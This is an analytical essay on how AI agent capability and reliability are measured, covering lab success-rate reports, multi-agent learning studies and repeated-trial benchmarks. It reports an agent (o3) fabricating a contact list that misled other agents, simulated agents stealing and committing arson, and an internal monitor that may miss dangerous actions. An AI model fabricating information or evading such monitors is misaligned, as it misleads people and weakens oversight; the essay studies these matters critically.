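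Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. It supports this partly by comparing METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. But METR's figure measures how long tasks take people, while the other measures how long the agent runs. If an agent took 42 minutes to do a job that takes a person five hours, it would match both figures while using its full ability. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures, but it does so in the main text. It could test its conclusion more convincingly by offering automatic approval to a random half of new users and checking whether their results got worse.

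### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's reports of September and November 2026 cover a narrower group of users but measure whether the agents succeed. The tasks are the everyday work that people in the company's research organisation, including scientists, managers and infrastructure staff, give to coding agents.

In OpenAI's September report, an "agentic classifier", an AI system that can take several steps to investigate a case, judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

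Leaving out uncertain outcomes can skew the measured success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The excluded tasks are unlikely to be random, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is sound.

From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, the claim is compatible with the frequent interventions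 and does not cover unaided work.

The November report gives separate figures for work that agents finished on their own. It uses an updated method, so its figures are not a direct continuation of the September series. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents finished alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rise was proportionally larger for the longer tasks, but agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of them alone.

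The rates also differ by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Type of work | Finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
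| Communication (August–October) | 69% |
| Analysis (August–October) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (August–October) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

The rows with dates are broad categories, and the others are specific tasks that may fall within them. Agents do best at work that is mainly reading and reporting, and worst at building or changing systems that other work depends on. According to TechRadar, some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. The accuracy of the success rates therefore depends on how well the classifier detects such mistakes.

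Finishing an assigned task is different from deciding which task is worth doing. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for training GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had contributed key insights.

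The amount of agent work has grown much faster than the success rates. In October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once. Nobody can watch four agents as closely as one, so interventions per session may fall simply because people are busier.

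### Google's chart

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of its internal work when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts Google's 80% horizon at around nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

Naam, who uses the companies' data to criticise forecasts of rapid progress, puts the equivalent figure for OpenAI at 16 minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The companies' tasks also differ, so the gap between nine and 16 minutes does not show that OpenAI has better agents.

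Failing one in five nine-minute tasks seems high for systems that sometimes complete work lasting several hours. Task length alone probably doesn't explain it. A researcher may ask for something impossible or forget to mention a necessary file, and the agent will then fail whether the task is short or long.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks given to an agent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that also counts work done without AI. The index is meant to show AI's share of the research and development behind new AI models.

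Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate instance of Claude assigned a level from AL0 to AL5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

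By August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none had reached AL5, so AI collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it (AL3).

A modest improvement in Claude's capability could have produced the jump from 1% to 26%, because the scale has only six levels and many kinds of work may have been just below AL4 in February. If most of the remaining work is now in the middle of AL3, the next improvement of the same size will raise the index much less.

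The index also doesn't measure how often the work Claude leads succeeds, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is the share of tasks completed successfully without human help.

A more serious problem is that Claude is both investigator and rater. If Claude tends to overestimate its own part in a project, the second instance probably does too and is unlikely to correct the error. A constant bias would affect the level of the index more than its growth, but a change in how staff write about AI in their messages could look like growth. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. People could rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the two sets of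 ratings agreed.

Anthropic also reported how it supervises these agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Other software may therefore still supervise agents that work without human approval. The low share of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the monitor misses many of them.

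### Which tasks end up in the log

People choose what to delegate, so a log is not a random sample of their work. The overall success rate is an average over different kinds of tasks:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the success rate on the first kind of task and w₁ is that kind's share of all delegated tasks, and so on for the other kinds. S can rise because the agents improve, which raises the p's, or because people delegate more of the tasks agents already do well, which changes the w's.

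OpenAI warns that part of the gain since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to serve models (25%). If monitoring grew from one task in five to four in five, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to about 68% without any improvement in the agents.

Such changes probably do not explain the whole gain. The lowest rate in the table by type of work is 25%, so no mix of those types, at those rates, could average as low as March's 23%. This argument is not conclusive, because the table may omit some types of work or include tasks outside the two-to-four-hour range, and researchers may have chosen easier tasks of each type. OpenAI could settle much of the question by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks. Giving the agents from both months the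 same saved set of real tasks would be better still.

Selection can also hide progress, since people hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent. Suppose that in March the shop's owner delegates 80 routine orders and 20 negotiations with new suppliers, and the agent succeeds at 75% of the orders and 10% of the negotiations, or 62 of the 100 jobs. By October the agent succeeds at 90% of orders and 40% of negotiations, but the owner now delegates 40 orders and 60 negotiations, so it succeeds at 60 of the 100 jobs. Its overall success rate has fallen even though it has become much better at both kinds of work. Grouping tasks by estimated human time, as OpenAI does, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

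It is not obvious how to count failures caused by unclear instructions. Someone measuring what an agent can do should exclude them or, like Naam, adjust for them. An employer should probably include them, because its staff will write unclear instructions too. Some of these failures may also be partly the agent's fault, because a colleague who knew the project could have guessed what the instructions meant.

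Companies also decide which figures to publish, so a company could track ten measures and report only the three that rose fastest. OpenAI published some unflattering results, such as the 25% for serving code, but outsiders can't examine the sessions or check the classifier's judgments. Naam complains that Anthropic releases less detail than OpenAI and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor figures such as the index.

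Evaluators can avoid the problem of delegation by choosing real tasks themselves. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) collected work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average, though this does not mean they finished 65% of the tasks to a usable standard. The tasks come from a single small organisation, but none were left out because an agent was likely to fail at them.

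## Experiments with groups: whether agents learn from one another

Anthropic's figures on its roughly 30,000 internal agents show how much the agents do, but not whether one agent's findings improve another's work. If agents can learn from one another, a group could keep improving while the model behind it stays the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large groups of agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations.

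### What counts as learning

To show that agents learn from one another, agents that share what they learn have to beat agents with the same resources that can't share, as in the chain of twenty shops. A group can do better without learning by dividing up the work or by voting, which removes some mistakes. If three agents each answer correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, although no agent knows more than before. Five agents also use about five times as much computing power as one, so a fair comparison gives the single agent five times the budget.

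### Cultural accumulation

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, turned the test into an inequality:

R_T(last of G generations) > R_{G×T}(one agent)

R is the reward agents earn after training, T is the experience an agent gets in one lifetime, and G is the number of generations. With five generations of 100,000 steps each, agents in the last generation have to outperform an agent trained for 500,000 steps.

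The agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In one task they had to work out a hidden sequence of digits. In another they had to visit goals on a grid in an unknown order, seeing only the nine squares in front of them. The third task was a travelling salesperson problem, in which an agent looks for a short route through several cities without knowing where all of them are.

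Each generation passes on only its behaviour. In the main training experiments, each generation starts from random weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). As it practises, it can watch members of the previous generation, which no longer learn, doing the same task. These predecessors are always visible at first, but they appear less and less often, and by the end of training the newcomer is on its own. It gets no reward for imitation, so copying increases its reward only when it helps with the task.

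After one handover, agents did better on the digit task than the single agent did in five lifetimes. On the travelling salesperson problem they needed two handovers, and later generations added little. On the grid, they beat an agent that had trained for as long as four generations combined.

Part of this gain may come from starting afresh, because a network that trains for a long time can get stuck in behaviour it learned early on, and a new generation doesn't have that problem. Cook and colleagues tested this on the digit task by resetting the last two layers of some networks during training. Resetting helped the single agent, but combining resets with predecessors to watch worked better than either alone, so fresh starts don't explain the whole gain.

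The budgets were less equal than the inequality suggests, because each generation had between three and eight agents and the inequality counts the experience of only one. With five agents per generation, the population gets five times as much experience as is counted. This weakens the claim that generations use a fixed budget better than one long-lived agent. It doesn't explain why newcomers with random weights get further in one lifetime than the first generation did in the same time. They probably do so because they watch their predecessors.

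In a second set of experiments, agents first trained alongside an expert that made deliberate mistakes. Their weights then stayed fixed, and they learned only through what they remembered within an episode. On the digit task, if the expert was too accurate, the agents relied on it and explored too little. If it was too random, they never learned to use other agents' behaviour.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

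Coding agents can edit the program they run on and pass on those edits, which is more direct than passing on behaviour. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of all working agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The underlying language model never changes, so all the improvement comes from changes to the harness.

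After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. One would expect this, because the agent that scores best out of many on a small sample has usually been a little lucky.

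These scores reflect the models of early 2025, so the comparisons with two controls are of more lasting interest. In one control, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so agents that had become better at programming never modified their successors. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. The other control had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The full system scored higher than both controls on both benchmarks. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

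The improvements also carried over to models the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a 200-task sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But some of the new features make an agent try a task several times and choose the best attempt, so part of the higher score may come from using more compute per task. A stricter control would give the original agent the same number of attempts and a model to choose among them.

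### Sharing between branches

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherits from its ancestors but learns nothing from agents in other branches, so a useful tool invented in one branch stays there. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents learn across branches. Their system picks two parents at a time and shows each of them both parents' code changes, along with a failed task attempt from each parent and the log of that attempt. Each parent then produces a modified copy of itself.

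The comparison system followed the Darwin Gödel Machine, with isolated branches. Weng and colleagues gave it twice as many rounds because it produces one agent per round instead of two, so both methods generated the same number of agents on the same schedule of models, at similar cost. The sharing system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the isolated one.

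The history of the tools suggests that sharing helped. Of nine important tools that appeared during the runs, the best agent in the sharing system had eight and the best isolated agent had five. Other branches of the isolated system had found the missing four, but those tools never reached its best agent.

The size of the SWE-bench gap is less certain because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. The 56.7% score fits 34 out of 60 tasks but no whole number out of the full benchmark's 500, while 71.0% fits 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. A result of 34 out of 60 also has a 95% interval of about 44% to 68%. The Polyglot comparison looks more reliable because both scores fit 60 tasks, with 53 and 41 solved. The systems also choose parents differently, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

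Other successors change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole family lines are, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents rewrite the procedure that produces their successors, which was partly fixed in the original. Some agents added a persistent memory and a record of which changes had worked. Procedures developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for grading maths solutions. Almost all of that benefit came from the improved procedure, not from the agents that had done the earlier tasks. This is evidence that agents can pass on a way of improving as well as a finished tool. Zhang and colleagues caution that the benchmarks and language models were fixed, and that they have not shown self-accelerating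 improvement.

### When a team helps and when it gets in the way

Teams of agents can also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to learning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and checks it. In a decentralised team, members debate with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct contact between members.

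The study covers nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs. For example, an increase from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +81%.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
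| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the effect of using a team instead of a single agent was close to zero (−0.3%). Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news about its regulators. Crafting is a short sequence of steps, and a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though any of them could see both at once, and the team used up its budget on messages.

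Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the study's most robust statistical result, although decentralised teams still gained 6% on office work. The strongest models in the study date from 2025. Newer models exceed 45% on more tasks, so if the pattern holds, they will gain less from working in teams.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produce, and do not count wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. It is still plausible that independent teams amplify errors more than centralised ones, because no other agent catches a mistake before it reaches the final answer. But a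 more elaborate structure is not always safer. Misread messages and clashing assignments were far more common in hybrid teams (12.4%) than in centralised ones (1.8%).

The study set out to give every design the same budget, but its efficiency figures raise doubts about whether it did. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall, yet the teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. If both figures are right, the teams used about three times as many tokens, and the table makes them look better than they would on an equal budget.

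Token use can also limit team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications. Groups of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger groups used more. Neither study tests whether a team improves from one job to the next.

### Watching groups for weeks

AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest, follows groups of agents for much longer. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory that lasts between sessions, and they share a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the organisers gave 19 models a series of 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. The organisers record the chat, the agents' memories and summaries of their reasoning.

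False information spread easily among the agents. AI Village reports that while they were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the group lost more than eight hours because the other agents believed the list existed. Agents also shared useful information. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest with no sharing in the chat, agents stayed with the first game they found.

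That repeat is the closest AI Village comes to a control, but its review of the year gives no scores or number of runs for it. The organisers also tried a few goals with a single agent, which was usually about as effective as the whole group. Agents improved during the year, but newer models kept replacing older ones and the daily running time doubled, so the improvement doesn't show that agents learned from one another. The organisers describe the results as "existence proofs", not controlled measurements.

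*Emergence World*, from Emergence AI, a company that develops agents, put ten agents in each of five simulated towns, where they had to earn energy to survive and could talk, vote, steal or commit arson. The towns had the same rules and roles but different models. The system logs every action and stores each agent's memories, diary and relationships.

Over about two weeks, the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded no crimes and all ten agents survived. Gemini 3 Flash's town recorded 683 crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two, but they failed to look after themselves and all died within seven days. In a fifth town with mixed models, agents running on Claude did commit crimes.

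Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but adds that it makes no causal claims about the models. The Claude agents in the mixed town may have copied their neighbours, or they may have reacted to threats and shortages that the Claude-only town didn't have. The figures come from one representative run of each town, although the company says the general pattern was the same in others. An experiment could separate the two explanations by moving one Claude agent from the mixed town to a new, peaceful one with its memory intact, and another with its memory erased. If only the first went on stealing, it would have brought the habit with it. That would show that a behaviour had spread, but not that the group had become more capable.

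### Four conditions with one budget

A basic experiment on population-level learning needs four conditions. Suppose the owner of a chain of shops has a practice budget of 40 million tokens.

1. One agent gets the whole budget.
2. Four isolated agents get 10 million tokens each.
3. Four agents with the same budgets share results, such as which wholesaler sells the cheapest milk.
4. Four agents with the same budgets share methods, such as asking three wholesalers for quotes before ordering.

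All four conditions use the same model, harness and practice tasks. Writing and reading shared notes counts towards the budget, as does any computation used to judge the agents' work. After practice, sharing stops and each agent takes a test alone, with its own notes and whatever it received from others. The evaluator averages the scores within each group, because reporting only the best of four would reward luck.

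The test should have one part with the wholesalers from the practice stage and another with new ones. A shared price list helps only in the first part, while a good method may help in both. These invented success rates show how to interpret the results.

| Condition | Familiar wholesalers | New wholesalers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54% | 45% |
| Isolated agents | 42% | 38% |
| Sharing results | 60% | 39% |
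| Sharing methods | 57% | 52% |

With familiar wholesalers, splitting the budget lowers the score by 12 points (first two rows). Sharing results more than makes up for this, but the benefit almost disappears when the wholesalers change. Even with new wholesalers, agents that share methods score 14 points higher than isolated agents and also beat the single agent with the whole budget. Without the isolated agents, the experimenter would have seen a gain of only 7 points and could not have told how much sharing contributed. The comparison with the single agent shows whether the owner needs a group.

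To test whether learning accumulates, the evaluator can repeat the practice and the test over several generations, each time replacing all the agents with new ones that receive only the notes. Each condition needs the same total budget over all generations. If the sharing groups' lead over the isolated agents grows from one generation to the next, the new agents are building on the notes they inherit.

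Agents that share notes also share mistakes, so a group of four counts as one observation. With ten groups per condition, the experiment needs 40 separate runs. Cook and colleagues could repeat their experiments ten times because many took less than 20 minutes on a single graphics chip. Weng and colleagues estimate that one full run on SWE-bench costs roughly $13,000, so 40 runs would cost about $520,000. On Polyglot, at about $1,500 a run, they would cost about $60,000.

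## Repeated and altered tests: how brittleness cancels gains

Two very different agents can both have an average success rate of 70%. One completes the same seven of a shop's ten weekly jobs every week and fails at the other three, so the owner can do those herself. The other has a 70% chance of completing each job every week, so she never knows which ones to check. Evaluators tell the two apart by repeating tasks. They also make small changes to tasks, such as rewording an instruction, to see whether the agent still succeeds. A reliable agent passes both kinds of test, while a brittle one does much worse after a small change.

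### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k. If every attempt at every task has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.7 and three tries, the unpredictable agent scores 97% on pass@k and 34% on pass^k. The predictable agent scores 70% on both, because repetition never changes its results. The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much outcomes vary between tries. Like the 50% horizon, pass@k suits work in which a failed try matters little, while pass^k suits work in which it matters a lot.

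The second measure became known through τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024. In τ-bench, an agent does customer service work, issuing refunds and changing bookings under a written policy. Repeated tests matter for such a job because two customers with the same request should get the same answer.

Faulty tasks in the benchmark also distort measures of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks. An agent that handles such a task correctly every time is marked as failing every time.

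The gap is still large in newer tests. MacAgentBench has 676 tasks, such as reading a version number in one program and setting a reminder in another, across 25 Mac applications. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best combination of model and harness solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% in all four.

### Three identical runs in ShellBench

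*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with a cluttered workspace, with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. In November 2026 the researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, leaving out one combination of model and harness. They used three levels of reasoning effort and tried each task three times at each setting, for a total of 53,100 runs.

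On average, agents passed 44.4% of single attempts. They passed at least once in three tries on 61.2% of tasks and all three times on 28.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average, the figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%. If Astra's chance of passing were 62.5% on every task, it would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of them. Its chance of passing instead varied by task. It passed all three attempts on about half of the tasks, none on a quarter, and one or two on the remaining quarter.

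The table shows the six models with the highest single-attempt scores, in per cent. The last two columns give the best and worst harness for passing all three attempts.

| Model | One attempt | All three | Best harness | Worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 54.7 (Codex) | 37.7 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 53.0 (Hermes) | 44.0 (Codex) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 45.8 | 50.0 (Hermes) | 35.0 (Claude Code) |
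| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 44.8 | 51.0 (Codex) | 33.3 (Claude Code) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 26.0 | 35.7 (Pi) | 13.7 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 32.3 (OpenClaw) | 26.0 (Claude Code) |

Muse Wonder Full succeeds slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5 on single attempts but is less likely to succeed three times in a row, so a ranking by average success can hide a difference in reliability.

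These scores depend on strict grading. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, and most tasks have five to 13. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits four people and name the files that support its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed only because the agent did not name the required files. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's single-attempt score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

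Some of the inconsistency may also come from the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When the researchers had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that did equally good work three times could therefore appear unreliable. In a separate check of individual criteria, people confirmed 186 of the grader's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because one mistaken fail on a criterion fails the whole run, true success rates may be somewhat higher than those published.

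### What changing the harness does

Single-attempt scores, averaged over the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in scores to the model and 0.4% to the harness. The remaining 4% comes from particular pairings of model and harness, along with chance. A pairing can matter a great deal to someone who uses only that one. For example, Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

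Repetition makes such differences more visible. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of single attempts in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, a ratio of about 1.5. When three passes in a row were required, the ratio was 2.6. One reason may be that 18.9% of its runs in Claude Code apparently left no files, compared with none in Pi. A run with no saved answer fails even if the agent read the records correctly.

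A change meant to raise scores can also lower them, depending on the harness. Greater reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 61.0% to 64.0% in Codex but lowered it from 61.3% to 46.0% in Pi.

MacAgentBench found a much larger average effect of the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks on the first try in OpenClaw, but 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude in the bare setup but worse in OpenClaw. The two studies are compatible because all five harnesses in ShellBench give the model files and tools, most of which the bare setup lacks.

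Much of OpenClaw's advantage on the Mac came from ready-made recipes for common chores. On tasks with a matching recipe, it reached 89.4% with Claude, while an agent working from screenshots reached 55.9%. Help Net Security reports that on tasks without a recipe, the advantage disappeared and most models did worse in OpenClaw than in the bare setup. A shop owner whose ordering process is too unusual to match a recipe would therefore gain little from OpenClaw, despite its higher average.

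### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability has improved as fast as accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling. They grouped twelve measures into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

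| Dimension | Test | What the measures capture |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, make tools fail, change data formats | How much of the original success rate survives |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Whether its confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

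Consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over the five runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Robustness is the success rate after a change divided by the rate before it, capped at 1. If an agent drops from 80% to 60% when someone rephrases its instructions, its robustness is 0.75.

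One measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. When an agent fails, the squared gap is 0.81 if it was 90% sure and 0.09 if it was 30% sure. To use the agent's confidence ratings, the owner also needs them to be higher for orders it gets right than for orders it gets wrong. If it gives every order 70% and gets 70% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average but does not help her decide which orders to check.

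Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but often performed them in a different order. Even the newest models gave inconsistent results.

Recent models did improve on other measures. Their confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules. They also became better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, although the study tested only some of the changes an agent would meet at work. Many models still had trouble with reworded instructions, as did some robot policies in LIBERO-Plus.

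Part of the lag follows from how the study measures consistency. An agent that never succeeds at a task is perfectly consistent. If its successor succeeds in three runs out of five, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most people would prefer the successor. An improving agent therefore looks less reliable for a while. This may also be one reason smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

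They anticipate the objection that a perfect agent would also be perfectly reliable, and reply that current agents are far from perfect. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails on a fixed set of tasks, which people can learn to avoid, and the other may fail on any task. This difference is a good reason to publish consistency alongside accuracy, but the slow rise of the combined score is weaker evidence that agents have become no more dependable. The study used one harness per benchmark, and models released since may behave differently.

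Safety needs to be measured separately because an average can hide a few serious failures. Of the 26,151 ShellBench runs that met every criterion for correct work, 9.9% failed a safety criterion, for instance by disclosing private information.

### A constant rate of failure

Reliability also affects how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. In this model, an agent has twice as many chances to fail on a task that takes a human twice as long.

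Suppose the chance of failing in any short stretch of human time is λ multiplied by its length. The probability of getting through t minutes is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon, T50, this probability is one half, so λ = ln 2 / T50. Substituting that value gives

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

T50 is a half-life measured in human time, so every further T50 minutes halves the chance of success. The 80% horizon is the time t at which S(t) = 0.8, which gives t/T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

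An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would thus have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes, a 90% horizon of 36 minutes and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. If horizons double every seven months and the model is right, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does.

Ord's model predicts a steeper decline in success on longer tasks than METR observed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the three times the model predicts. Real agents failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than a single half-life predicts. For the four-hour agent, Ord's model gives a 6% chance of completing a 16-hour task,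 compared with 23% on the example METR curve used earlier.

Ord later changed his mind, writing in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). He concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. He might have been too quick to abandon the constant rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same decline.

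For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Within each task, its failure rate stays constant. Averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, or 0.22 times as long. These averages make failure appear to become less likely as the agent works, but only because the long tasks it completes come mostly from the easier half.

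Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in four runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one, even if the rate differs between tasks, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found the horizon for four successes was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which means that an agent that has succeeded at a task once is more likely to succeed again than it would be with a constant failure rate.

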